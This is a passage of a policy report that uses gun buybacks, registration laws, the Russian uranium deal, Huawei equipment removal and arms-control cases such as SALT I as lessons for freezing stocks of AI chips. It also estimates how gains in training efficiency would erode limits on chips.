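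The scheme opened on 2 November 2026 at six police stations. All their appointments soon filled up, and the state planned to open bookings at another 34 stations in December, according to UA.News' *Gun buyback begins in New South Wales*, summarising an ABC report. The limits already apply to people buying guns, but the state had not yet required existing owners to meet them. Opposition parties have promised to repeal some or all of the limits if they win the next election, so an owner who expects them to win has a reason to wait.

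Most of Australia has not joined the gun buyback. The Australian Capital Territory agreed to take part after the federal government offered to pay 75 per cent of the costs, compared with 50 per cent in New South Wales, according to Xinhua's *Australian capital joins gun buyback scheme* (2026). Queensland, Tasmania and the Northern Territory have declined, according to Orange City Life's *Buyback bookings*.

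A limit on how many guns a person may own also leaves each owner some guns. Orange City Life reports that one of the Bondi attackers legally owned six. He could have kept four under a limit of four and all six under a limit of ten, though he might have lost his licence under the state's stricter background checks.

### New Zealand in 2019

In March 2019 a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch. Parliament banned most semi-automatic firearms within four weeks, and owners had until 20 December to hand them in for payment. Police held 605 local collection events, and 93 per cent of the people surveyed at 19 of them were positive about the experience.

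By February 2020, owners had surrendered 61,332 newly banned firearms or had gunsmiths modify them to comply. Police estimates of the original number ranged from about 55,000 to 240,000. The lowest estimate was clearly too low, since it was smaller than the number surrendered or modified, but the scheme could still have reached anywhere from 26 per cent of the banned firearms to nearly all of them. Economists who reviewed the estimates concluded that even a large investment would not make them reliable. Import records did not separate the banned types, and owners could turn a permitted gun into a banned one by changing its parts. The Auditor-General, John Ryan, therefore could not say whether the scheme had been worth the money.

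The police did have records for one class of gun, military-style semi-automatics, because owners had needed a special endorsement on their licences. The police had listed between 13,175 and 15,037 of these guns. By 20 February 2020 owners had handed in 10,009, and officials were still processing another 4,211, some of which belonged to people seeking permission to keep them. Based on the higher count, that left about 817, which the police were following up. The police had accounted for about 95 per cent of that count but had collected only about two-thirds.

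The police expected total compensation to be about NZ$120 million, less than the NZ$150 million the government had set aside. Running the scheme cost up to NZ$35 million, nearly double the original estimate, which police had made quickly from limited information about the Australian scheme.

### Canada's declarations and collections

Canada began paying businesses for banned assault-style firearms in November 2024. By the end of April 2025, businesses had claimed compensation for 12,195 firearms, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress update of the Assault-Style Firearms Compensation Program*, and the government says it collected and destroyed more than 12,000. The program reopened to businesses in 2026, and by the June deadline they had claimed compensation for more than 61,900 additional firearms.

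Individuals couldn't declare their guns for the buyback until January 2026, nearly six years after the first ban, and then had ten weeks to do so. They declared about 68,000, Public Safety Canada reported in June. The government had set aside money for 136,000 (Bronskill, 2026, *Gun buyback tally of over 67,000 firearms falls well short*).

The money set aside does not show how many of the guns existed. In an answer to Parliament, the cabinet estimated that individuals held 166,555, as the conservative outlet Juno News' *Liberal gun ‘buyback’ hits roadblock* reports. Owners declared about 41 per cent of that number. But in the same answer, the cabinet put the total for individuals and businesses at about 180,000. That leaves only about 13,400 for businesses, which claimed more than five times as many (74,073).

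Part of the gap may come from what counts as a firearm, since businesses could claim for lower receivers, the part of a rifle that houses the trigger mechanism. But the estimate for businesses was so far off that there is little reason to trust the one for individuals. Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, so it has records for only some of the banned models.

Twelve days before declarations closed, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the challenge to the 2020 ban, which gave owners a reason not to declare their guns. An owner who expected the court to strike down the ban could keep the gun and give up the payment. The government later extended the amnesty but did not reopen the payment scheme.

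No final totals are available. Gunn Reid's *Ottawa won't say what its gun buyback has cost or collected*, in the right-wing outlet Rebel News, reports that the government told Parliament on 18 November 2026 that it would report the guns collected and compensation paid when the programme ended. The government had expected to finish by October. Rebel News' *Public Safety Canada lists $58.4 million in buyback payouts to gun owners* reports that the government's spending records include a late September entry for C$58.4 million in payments to individuals, but the entry does not give the number of guns.

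Canada's gun buyback has a budget of C$742.5 million, including up to C$248.6 million for compensation. If the government spends the rest and collects every gun that owners have declared or claimed, costs other than compensation will be about C$3,500 per gun. In New Zealand, they were about NZ$570 per gun.

### Buying Russia's weapons uranium

In 1993 the United States agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years. Russia needed money, and the American government feared that thieves or hostile states might get the uranium. The two countries planned to turn the uranium into fuel for American power stations, so that electricity customers would cover most of the cost.

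Weapons uranium is about 90 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Reactor fuel usually contains less than 5 per cent. Russian plants diluted the weapons uranium with uranium at about 1.5 per cent. To reach 4.4 per cent, each tonne needs x tonnes of the weaker material:

90 + 1.5x = 4.4(1 + x)

This gives x = 29.5, so one tonne of weapons uranium makes about 30 tonnes of fuel. The full 500 tonnes produced more than 14,000 tonnes, which for years supplied about half the fuel for American reactors.

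The two sides first expected the deal to be worth about $12 billion. After disputes over price, they linked payments to market prices, and Russia eventually received about $17 billion. That is about $850,000 for the uranium in each warhead, assuming 25 kilograms per warhead.

American monitors visited the Russian plants, and instruments on the pipes measured how much uranium flowed through and how enriched it was. The monitors did not watch Russia take the warheads apart, so they could confirm that Russia had diluted weapons-grade uranium but not which weapon it came from. Russia then shipped the fuel abroad, where Russia could not enrich it again.

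The last shipment arrived in December 2013, completing the contract. Outside experts estimate that Russia still had more than 600 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, give or take about 120 tonnes. The purchase therefore removed roughly 40 per cent of the stock. Russia had stopped making this material for weapons in the late 1980s, so it was not replacing what it sold.

### Removing Huawei and ZTE equipment

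The US government considers network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE a threat to national security. In November 2022 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecoms regulator, stopped approving new models of this equipment, but those it had already approved could still be sold and used.

A separate programme, "rip and replace", pays smaller telecoms companies to remove the equipment, destroy it and install substitutes. The FCC judged $4.98 billion of the companies' claimed costs reasonable, but Congress had provided only $1.9 billion, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The shortfall held up the work until Congress let the FCC borrow the other $3.08 billion in December 2024. The FCC has since repaid the loan, partly with proceeds from an auction of radio frequencies, according to RBR's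 *FCC Repays Big Treasury Loan Following Auction Success*.

Companies with no more than two million customers then received full funding and had until 8 May 2026 to finish. By 15 June they had certified removing all the listed equipment in 53 of 126 projects, or 42 per cent. That percentage doesn't measure how much equipment was removed, because projects differ in size and many unfinished ones were partly complete.

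Money was no longer the main obstacle. In the latest progress reports, about 35 per cent of companies mentioned trouble getting replacement equipment, twice the share six months earlier. Others lacked workers or permits, or lost time to bad weather. One company had to move a migratory bird's nest from a pole, and another in Alaska transported materials by barge and helicopter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Grants 26 Rip and Replace Extensions* (2026). Neenan's *Guthrie, Pallone Introduce Bill to Increase Oversight of FCC Covered List* (2026) reports that in September the FCC gave four companies more time, in one case until March 2027.

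The FCC accepts companies' certificates, but it also checks invoices and inspects sites. In May 2026 it proposed a $14,000 penalty for a company that had refused to let inspectors into two premises. It classifies fewer than one in a thousand payments as improper.

While these companies were removing old equipment, others could still import and sell models approved before 2022. In a public notice in June 2026, the FCC ended most of this trade but let people keep using equipment they had already bought. It refused requests for a longer transition because sellers would have used the time to "flood the U.S. market". It also rejected an exemption for spare parts and a suggestion that it pay users to replace their equipment. The ban is narrower for some makers, including the camera company Hikvision. Shops may still sell these makers' approved products for ordinary uses.

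In July the FCC voted to bar new devices that contain important Huawei components, according to CNA's *FCC votes to bar sales of devices with parts from Chinese firms*. It has also proposed a similar ban on importing and selling certain drones it had already approved. Stopping sales before paying for removal would have been cheaper, since every unit sold in the meantime added to the equipment in use.

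### When payment removed most of the stock

New Zealand's buyback of specially licensed guns is the clearest success. Their owners had the same prices and deadline as everyone else, but the police knew who they were and could contact those who did not come forward. These owners had also passed stricter checks than most, so they may have been more willing to comply. Without records for the other guns, nobody can tell how much difference it made that the police knew who these owners were.

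Canada combined payment with a ban on keeping the guns, but owners had reason to doubt that the ban would last. Telecoms companies that accepted the money were clearly required to remove their equipment, but they could not finish without replacement parts and permits. The uranium contract covered less than half of the stock, but Russia delivered all it had promised because the deal had one seller, a product that buyers wanted and a quantity that both sides could measure.

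Payment is therefore most likely to remove an entire stock when officials have a list of holders, the holders believe they will have to comply, and the government can pay for every item. Someone must also check that each item is gone, and new supply must already have stopped. Powerful AI chips in data centres could meet these conditions if governments recorded who held them before offering to pay.

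## Enforcing limits on existing holders

A buyback relies on holders coming forward. When they don't, officials have to know who has the item, notice that the holder is breaking the rule, act on the breach and confirm that the item is gone. Suppose officials know 80 per cent of holders, notice 80 per cent of those holders' breaches, act on 80 per cent of the breaches they notice and confirm removal in 80 per cent of those cases. They then deal with only 41 per cent of all breaches (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If they know only 10 per cent of holders, they can deal with at most 10 per cent of breaches, even if they carry out the other three steps perfectly.

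### Asking owners to register

New York and Connecticut banned the sale of many semi-automatic rifles in 2013, and Illinois did the same in 2023. All three states let existing owners keep their guns if they registered them by a deadline. Few owners seem to have registered, though nobody knows how many of these guns there were.

| State | Deadline | Registered | Rough estimate of the total | Implied share |
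|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | End of 2013 | About 50,000 guns | 372,000 rifles | 13% |
| New York | April 2014 | 44,485 guns, from 23,847 owners | Up to 1 million owners | 2% |
| Illinois | End of 2023 | 68,992 guns, from 29,357 owners | 480,000 owners | 6% |

The New York estimate comes from the National Shooting Sports Foundation, the gun industry's trade association, according to The Trace's *Why the Low Turnout for New York's Assault Weapons Registry* (2015). The estimate is an upper limit, and the group has an interest in making the law look like a failure. The state had no better figure, and its police published the number of registrations only after a court ordered them to, according to GBH's *Flouting the Law, Some New Yorkers Won't Register Guns* (2015).

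Connecticut's estimate also comes from the industry. *Tens Of Thousands Flout Gun Registration Law, Risk Becoming Felons*, by the Hartford Courant columnist Haar, traces it to a 2011 report by the legislature's research office. The trade association had used national sales and manufacturing figures to estimate that Connecticut had 1.2 million rifles, of which 372,000 took high-capacity magazines. Some of those 372,000 did not count as assault weapons under the 2013 law, so the true share of assault weapons registered may be higher than 13 per cent.

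The gap for magazines is too large for errors of that kind to explain easily. The same report estimated that there were more than 2 million high-capacity magazines in Connecticut, but 36,932 people declared theirs by the deadline. Those people would have had to declare an average of 54 each to account for all of them.

The Illinois figure of 480,000 assumes that 20 per cent of the state's 2.4 million firearm licence holders own an AR-15, because 20 per cent of gun owners in a national poll said they had one. Some licence holders own no gun, and Illinois may not resemble the country. A gun dealers' group separately estimated compliance at between 4 and 8 per cent, according to the Lincoln Daily News. But gun sellers and others told the Chicago public radio station WBEZ (2024) that the new law had probably put "tens of thousands" of owners in breach. If 60,000 were in breach, about a third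 of affected owners had registered.

Owners could also comply without registering. The Illinois State Police's *Protect Illinois Communities Act, Regulation on Assault Weapons* says residents need not register guns they keep outside the state, and the head of the state rifle association said many people were moving theirs. One dealer offered to sell customers a manually operated bolt that would make an AR-15 legal. They could swap it out if a court struck down the law.

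The state also made registration harder than it needed to be. It opened the online portal in October 2023, less than three months before the deadline, and adopted its final rules only after the deadline had passed. Some owners did not know that the law covered certain pistols and shotguns. According to Bishop (2024), in *About 1.2% of legal Illinois gun owners registered banned items before deadline*, registrations nearly doubled in the last week before the deadline. More than 6,000 people registered another 11,802 guns in January, even though they had to admit they were late.

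### Why an owner would register

Owners who fear that the state will later use the list to confiscate their guns have a reason not to register. The benefit of registering depends on how they want to use the guns. A Connecticut dealer told Cohen (2014), in *New Law Stubs Toe On A Tough Unknown*, that he registered because he could not safely take an unregistered rifle out of the house to shoot it. An owner who keeps a rifle in a closet gains much less from registering.

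The risk of punishment was small in all three states. Failure to register was a felony in Connecticut, but Michael Lawlor, the governor's criminal justice adviser, said the state would not go looking for offenders and that a first offence by an otherwise law-abiding person would probably not lead to a felony conviction. In Illinois, more than 80 county sheriffs said they would not enforce the law. One was the sheriff of White County, where 23 of more than 4,300 licensed owners registered, according to an analysis by WBEZ (2024).

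Sheriffs who were willing to enforce the law also had few ways to do so. The sheriff's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago, supported the law but said it could find an unregistered rifle only by searching a home or car on suspicion of a crime. It added that search warrants for such cases were very hard to get. Officials who do not know who holds an item also have trouble detecting that someone has kept it unlawfully.

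Lawlor defended the Connecticut law by saying that it was meant to reduce the number of these guns in circulation, not to register every one, and that the ban on sales would do this over time. Canada's handgun figures support him in part, since that freeze has so far worked mainly by keeping new guns out. But without a register, a freeze provides no way to distinguish guns owned before it from those brought in later. A police officer who finds an unregistered rifle in Connecticut cannot easily tell whether its owner bought it there in 2010 or brought it from another state last month. When the owner of an unregistered gun dies, police have no record that the gun exists.

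Registrations can rise with time. In California, owners had registered only about 7,000 of an estimated 300,000 military-style guns when the first registration period ended in 1990. The Trace reports a later total of 145,253, after the state had widened the law several times. Owners in Illinois and Connecticut, however, now have a reason to wait before registering. A federal appeals court upheld the Illinois ban in July 2026, but the US Supreme Court had agreed a week earlier to hear challenges to similar bans in Cook County and Connecticut (Meisel 2026, *Appeals court upholds Illinois’ ban on assault weapons, high-capacity magazines*).

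A register of powerful AI chips could start from sales records and a few large buyers, but downloaded model weights would be at least as hard to register as the American rifles.

### Licence renewal as a check

A one-time register goes out of date as owners die, move or commit crimes. Canada keeps its list current by requiring every gun owner to renew their licence every five years. Of the 58,464 owners of registered firearms whose licences expired in 2025, about 93 per cent renewed.

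Officials follow up on the rest by telephone. An owner whose licence has expired gets six more months to renew. Officials make a reminder call 90 days into that period and a warning call 30 days after it ends. In 2025 the RCMP made 6,148 reminder calls and 2,141 warning calls. These figures suggest that most people who miss the date renew or dispose of their guns before officials have to warn them, although the two totals do not cover a single group of owners, because some calls concerned licences that expired in 2024.

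The check works because the register connects a lapsed licence to particular guns. Another 306,841 licences that expired in 2025 belonged to people with no registered firearm. Many of these people probably owned ordinary rifles or shotguns, which Canada no longer registers. When one of those owners fails to renew, officials don't know whether there is a gun to collect.

Renewal alone would be too slow, because an owner who became dangerous the day after renewing would not be reviewed for five years. Canada therefore screens licence holders continuously, and in 2025 the system sent provincial firearms officers an average of 185 notifications a day about people who might no longer qualify. Officers revoked 5,263 licences that year, most often because of a court order or a risk to other people. Since March 2025 they have also been able to suspend a licence for up to 30 days while they investigate.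 During a suspension, the owner may keep the guns but may not use them or acquire more.

None of these figures shows how many guns left their owners' homes, which is the final step. The year's count of 9,529 revoked registration certificates covers every cause, from court orders to lapsed licences.

### Known holders in California

California's experience shows that much work remains even when officials already have a name and a serial number. Since 2006 the state has compared its records of gun buyers with its records of people barred from owning a gun, for example because of a felony conviction, a restraining order or a mental health ruling. Anyone who appears in both and has not shown that they gave up their guns goes on a list called the Armed and Prohibited Persons System.

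On 1 January 2026, California's list of armed and prohibited people had 27,199 people on it, fewer than 1 per cent of the state's 3.76 million known gun owners, according to the California Department of Justice's *Armed and Prohibited Persons System Report 2025*. A year earlier it had 25,911, according to CSLEA (2025), a union for the state's law enforcement staff. During 2025 officials added 12,035 people and removed 10,746.

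The stock equation from the start of this report also applies to this list. Officials removed about 41 per cent of the people on it at the start of the year. If they keep removing that share and adding 12,035 people a year, the list will level off at about 29,000. More agents would lower that level, but the list cannot reach zero while new cases arrive.

The California State Auditor's *Armed Persons With Mental Illness* (2013) reported that more than 20,800 people on the list still had their guns, and the legislature provided $24 million that year to deal with them. SCVNews reported that agents had reduced the original backlog of 20,721 cases to 538 by the start of 2019. But over the same period officials had added more than 56,000 people to the list and removed about 53,000.

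Some of the delay happened before agents went into the field. The auditor surveyed 34 courts that seemed not to be reporting mental health rulings, and they admitted they had not reported about 2,300 rulings over three years. Many courts did not know the law required them to report. When the auditor checked eight staff decisions about whether someone belonged on the list, three were wrong. By early 2015, about 3,600 reports were waiting for a first review, six times the department's target, and staff had yet to review 257,000 older records of possible gun owners, according to California Healthline's *Audit*.

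Agents investigated 8,667 people in 2025, made about 26,000 contacts and recovered 1,437 guns, roughly one for every six people investigated, according to the California Department of Justice (2026). Of those guns, 402 were not in the records the agents were working from. Agents found 22 guns and more than 65,000 rounds of ammunition in one home in San Bernardino County.

Much of the work is confirming that someone no longer has a gun. Enforcement removed 4,461 people from the list that year, and the others who left it had died or their prohibitions had expired. Agents recovered only 1,035 of the guns on record, so they must have cleared at least three-quarters of those 4,461 people without seizing a listed gun. In many investigations, the local police already had the gun and had failed to record it. Staff must check each case by hand across several of the state's 11 firearms databases, and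 a single wrong digit in a serial number can keep someone on the list.

At the start of 2026, agents had run out of leads on 16,306 of the 27,199 people. Of these, 4,429 had left California and 1,680 were breaking only federal law, which state officers cannot enforce in these cases. In most of the other cases, agents could not find the person or could not find the guns. A 2019 law requires the department to say how many cases have waited more than six months, but it cannot because its computer systems do not track this.

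The department argues that the best time to take a gun is when its owner loses the right to keep it. A person who receives a domestic violence restraining order must give up any guns at once to the officer who serves it, or within 24 hours to the police or a dealer. They must then file a receipt with the court. Restraining orders accounted for 62 per cent of the people added to the list in 2025, so better enforcement of that rule would prevent many new cases. The same approach would suit an AI freeze that puts conditions on existing holders. It could require a data centre owner who lost permission to keep certain chips to prove within days that they had been removed, instead of adding the owner to a list for inspectors to work through later.

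### Canada's moving deadline

Canada has postponed enforcement of its ban on assault-style rifles for more than six years. When the government banned the first 1,500 models on 1 May 2020, it gave owners an amnesty until 30 April 2022. It extended the amnesty to October 2023 and then to October 2025 while it prepared a buyback. In October 2025 it moved the date to 30 October 2026, and in June 2026 it replaced that date with the current deadline of 90 days after the Supreme Court's decision, which is expected in 2027.

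The public safety minister, Gary Anandasangaree, said the government had extended the amnesty "out of respect for the court, out of respect for firearms owners", according to Narcity's *Ottawa extends amnesty for owners of banned firearms*. He also said he was confident of winning the case. Public Safety Canada said the extension would assure owners that they would not be prosecuted while the court considered it.

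PolySeSouvient objected that the minister acted before anyone had sought an injunction and long before any ruling. It said the extension would leave "highly lethal, prohibited weapons" in private hands for many more months. The government had won twice, in the Federal Court in 2023 and unanimously in the Federal Court of Appeal in 2025, so it had some grounds to keep its deadline and let the owners' lawyers try to block it in court.

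The Canadian Coalition for Firearm Rights, which is leading the challenge, had been ready to seek an injunction, according to *REMINDER*, a notice to its supporters (Wilson, 2026). The notice, published on the day of the old deadline, said owners could let the deadline pass "without worry". It also said that the minister had earlier ruled out another extension.

The owners' legal case is about the limits of cabinet power. Canadian law forbids the cabinet to ban a gun by regulation if it considers the gun reasonable for hunting or sport. The challengers say neither lower court considered whether people used the banned guns for those purposes. AM800 CKLW reports that they also argue the ban was unfair to hunters, sport shooters and collectors who had obeyed every rule and overnight had property they could not use and might go to prison for keeping. Saskatchewan, Alberta and Ontario support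 the challenge (Otis, 2026, *Opponents of assault-style firearm ban reach ‘end of the line’*).

The government replies that the cabinet may weigh public safety when it decides what is reasonable, and that thousands of other gun models remain legal for hunting and sport. The challengers say the ban affects hundreds of thousands of owners and users. The government estimates that between 3 and 5 per cent of gun owners owned one of the models banned in 2020, which would be about 67,000 to 112,000 of the people who held licences in 2021.

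The court heard the case on 9 and 10 November 2026. Until it rules, owners may keep the rifles but not use or sell them. The extension removes most of the risk of not declaring a rifle, because owners who didn't declare will have 90 days to dispose of theirs even if the challenge fails. Owners have also learned from four extensions that an announced deadline may move, so the next one is less likely to persuade them.

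As a third option, the government could have asked owners to hand over their rifles for safekeeping until the court ruled, and returned them if it lost. Illinois already lets people who are refused a firearm licence leave a banned gun with the police while they appeal. Storage would have protected the public without destroying property that might turn out to be lawful, though the police would have needed space for many thousands of rifles and a record of every owner.

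### Storage and destruction between states

Storing a citizen's gun with the police works because the citizen cannot take it back by force, whereas a government can usually retake its own weapons material if it is stored on its own territory. North Korea and Iran both accepted limits that left important items inside the country, monitored by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, and both later put those items back to use.

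In October 1994 North Korea agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The roughly 8,000 spent fuel rods it had recently removed from its Yongbyon reactor contained enough plutonium for several bombs. The rods went into sealed canisters in a storage pond and were to leave the country only once work on the new reactors was well advanced.

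The freeze lasted eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium and stopped the fuel oil shipments. On 12 December North Korea announced that it would restart its plutonium programme, and in less than three weeks it had broken the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors. It restarted the reactor in February 2003. In October 2003 it said it had finished extracting plutonium from the rods, and in October 2006 it tested its first nuclear bomb. If the rods had left the country in 1994, North Korea would have had to run the reactor for years to replace them.

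Iran's 2015 agreement with six world powers was stricter. Iran cut its installed centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, from about 19,000 to about 6,100, and put most of the rest into storage that the IAEA monitored. It also shipped about 11 tonnes of low-enriched uranium to Russia. The United States withdrew from the agreement in May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits in July 2019 and started reinstalling stored centrifuges the same year. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 per cent, above the 20 per cent it had reached before the deal and close to the 90 per cent used in weapons.

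In both countries the inspectors knew where the items were and noticed the breach at once, but no outside power could make either government put the items back. Monitored storage therefore gave other countries early warning, and its value depended on what they could do in response. AI chips in sealed storage would carry the same risk if they belonged to a government or to a company that its government chose to protect.

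The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in April 1997, required members to destroy the chemical weapons they already had within ten years, with a possible extension to April 2012. International inspectors verified the destruction. Russia finished in September 2017. The United States destroyed the last of its stock, a rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin, in Kentucky on 7 July 2023, more than 11 years after the final deadline. That completed the destruction of about 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents worldwide.

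Much of the American delay came from the difficulty of destroying nerve and mustard agents safely. Residents near some depots opposed incineration, so the government had to develop and build plants that neutralised the chemicals instead. During those years the remaining weapons, like the North Korean fuel rods, were intact and still held by their owner. But the stockpile kept shrinking, and a government that changed its mind would have had to manufacture replacements for whatever it had already destroyed.

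Destruction is also harder to agree on, because a government can't reverse it if the other side breaks its promises. North Korea kept its fuel rods partly as a guarantee that it would receive the power reactors, which never arrived.

Even a completed destruction programme covers only the weapons that members declare. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over its declared chemicals the following year, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in April 2017. Britain blamed Russia for poisoning a former spy in Salisbury with a nerve agent in March 2018, less than six months after Russia had finished destroying its declared stock.

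## Improvements to what a freeze lets people keep

Inspectors can confirm that nobody holds more items than the law allows and still miss a large increase in what those items can do. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze the number of missile launchers each had, and both then put more warheads on their missiles. AI chips and models can also improve after a cut-off date, probably much faster than missiles did.

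### Launchers and warheads under SALT I

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks began in November 1969. On 26 May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements, known together as SALT I. One limited missile defences. The other, the Interim Agreement, froze for five years the number of launchers, meaning silos on land or tubes in submarines that each hold one missile.

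Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union could start building new silos for long-range missiles, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, a history on the Federation of American Scientists website. Each could add launchers on submarines up to a ceiling, but only by dismantling the same number of older launchers. The totals therefore stayed at 1,710 American and 2,358 Soviet launchers.

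| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Land-based launchers in 1972, including those under construction | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Submarine launchers, starting level | 656 | 740 |
| Submarine launchers, ceiling | 710 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads, mid-1972 | About 5,700 | About 2,500 |
| Strategic warheads, start of 1979 | About 9,200 | About 5,000 |

The warhead figures are American estimates from the time and include weapons carried by bombers. In under seven years the American total grew by about 60 per cent and the Soviet total doubled.

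Most of the growth came from multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles, or MIRVs, which let one missile send several warheads to separate targets. The American Minuteman III carried three warheads and replaced a missile that carried one. *Special SALT BriefNotes MAY 1972* (1972), a set of American briefing notes, projected that MIRVs would increase the Minuteman force from about 1,100 warheads to about 2,100 without new silos. The agreement allowed this because it let both sides modernise their missiles as long as they did not significantly enlarge the silos.

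Each new warhead also had a much smaller yield, about 170 kilotons compared with 1.2 megatons. A Minuteman III could hit three times as many targets with less than half the total explosive force. The missile was more powerful by some measures and less powerful by others, but the number of accurate warheads mattered most for destroying an enemy's silos.

The Soviet Union followed a few years later. Its missiles were large enough to carry many warheads, and SALT I did not limit how many each could carry, as *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) explains. By the end of the decade, the Soviet Union had more warheads on land-based missiles than the United States did.

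### Why the negotiators left warheads out

The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to check the agreement without letting inspectors into their territory. Satellite photos could show how many silos there were, but not how many warheads were under a missile's nose cone. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying MIRVs, with inspections on the ground. The Soviet Union refused this, and proposed a ban on producing and deploying them that would still allow tests. The Americans had already tested MIRVs and the Soviets had not, so the Soviet proposal would have let the Soviets catch up.

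The United States also had a lead in warheads that it did not want to give up. According to an official Department of Defense history, this lead meant the Americans could accept fewer launchers. *Diverting the Arms Race*, a study of the talks, calls the policy the "MIRV mistake" of Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger. The lead was temporary, and the Soviet warheads that followed became one of Washington's main worries.

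Defenders of the agreement can argue that it stopped the Soviet Union from building more launchers. During the talks, the Soviet land-based force had grown from about 1,000 missiles to about 1,500, and it was growing by some 200 a year. Five more years at that pace would have added 1,000 missiles, each of which could later have carried several warheads. The United States had no plans for more launchers, so it gave up little. According to the briefing notes, however, the Soviets may not have intended to build more either.

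FAS describes the agreement as a holding action that gave the two sides time to negotiate further. In 1974 they agreed in outline to limit each side to 2,400 missiles and bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. SALT II, signed in 1979, also capped the number of warheads on each type of missile, but the US Senate never approved it. The first treaty to limit total strategic warheads, with inspectors to check them, came in 1991. The launcher freeze gave later negotiators a starting point, but warheads multiplied for almost two decades before a treaty in force limited them.

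### Capability per unit

The two kinds of growth fit into one formula:

total capability = number of units × capability per unit

A freeze limits the number of units, such as handguns or chips. A handgun made in 2020 will do no more in 2030 than it does now, so when the number of handguns in Canada falls by 2 per cent, their total capability falls by about as much. A chip's speed is also fixed, but better methods let people train a stronger model with the same amount of computation. Researchers use the term "effective compute" for the quantity of computing hardware adjusted for how much more each unit achieves as methods improve.

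MIRI's draft treaty relies on an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. Suppose that 10 per cent of chips fail each year and nobody replaces them. After three years 72.9 per cent are left, but each can do 27 times as much:

0.9³ × 27 ≈ 19.7

The smaller stock can do about 20 times as much as the original. Attrition alone would cancel the improvement only if two-thirds of the chips failed every year.

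Limits on small groups of chips weaken in the same way. Under the treaty, nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside a monitored building. The H100 is a data-centre chip made by Nvidia, and Scher and colleagues put the cost of 16 at about $500,000 in 2025. To stop unmonitored groups from becoming more capable, the treaty would have to lower the limit to 5.3 chips after one year, 1.8 after two and 0.6 after three, at which point inspectors would have to monitor people who owned a single chip.

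Sixteen H100s, each running at 40 per cent of its peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second, would perform about 2 × 10²³ operations in a year, a fifth of the treaty's limit for a training run. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same run would be worth about 5.4 × 10²⁴ operations by today's methods. That is more than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a strong Chinese model released in January 2025. In practice, sixteen chips might not have enough memory to train a model that large.

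A chip freeze would still prevent most of the growth in effective compute. The computation used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. With efficiency also improving threefold a year, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about 3,400-fold in three years. Under a freeze, it would grow 20-fold over the same three years as the stock of chips shrank. The gap would be smaller if companies devoted more of their existing chips to one training run.

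### Newer estimates of training efficiency

The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues. It covers only pretraining, so it leaves out everything developers do to a model afterwards. Most later estimates are higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, estimates about sixfold a year by its main method. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests 16-fold to 60-fold.

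A common way to measure gains in training efficiency is to pick a test score and track how fast the computation needed to reach it falls from model to model. With few models to compare, the results can be absurd. OpenAI's GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. If that fivefold gain recurred every month, efficiency would improve about 244 million-fold in a year. It is more likely that one company trained its model more efficiently than the other.

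In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Ho reviewed the evidence and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lay between twofold and 50-fold. The treaty's threefold figure is therefore plausible but probably too low. Over three years, a threefold yearly gain compounds to 27-fold, and a tenfold gain to 1,000-fold.

| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Capability of the stock after three years, with 10% of chips lost each year | Time until a 16-chip limit would have to fall to one chip |
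|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 6 times the original | 4 years |
| 3-fold | 20 times | 2.5 years |
| 10-fold | 729 times | 14 months |
| 50-fold | About 91,000 times | 8.5 months |

Even the twofold rate would far outpace the loss of chips. But all the rows assume that research continues at its recent speed, which a freeze might prevent.

### Why prices fall faster

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, published by Epoch AI in September, Roodman and Bye (2026) found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025 it cost about 30 cents a question to score 75 per cent on an exam in PhD-level science. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for 0.04 cents a question. The 13-fold figure is not a correction to the threefold estimate, which measures something else.

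This is the price of running a model, while the treaty's estimate is of the computation needed to train one. The two can move in opposite directions. Training a small model for much longer than usual takes more computation but makes every later answer cheaper. Prices also fall when new chips offer more for the money or when rivals undercut each other, and neither makes an installed chip do more. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a newly reached score fell 75-fold a year at first and about fivefold a year two years later. They suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium before competitors catch up.

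Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes in *The Price of Progress*. They found that prices for a given score had fallen fivefold to tenfold a year. To remove the effect of competition, they looked only at open-weight models, which carry little markup because any company can host them. They then divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left an improvement of about threefold a year from better methods.

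That remainder is the best guide to how many more answers a frozen stock of chips could produce each year. It matches the treaty's figure only by coincidence, since the remainder is about running models and the treaty's figure is about training them. Ho's review is the better reason to doubt the treaty's figure.

### Improving a model after its release

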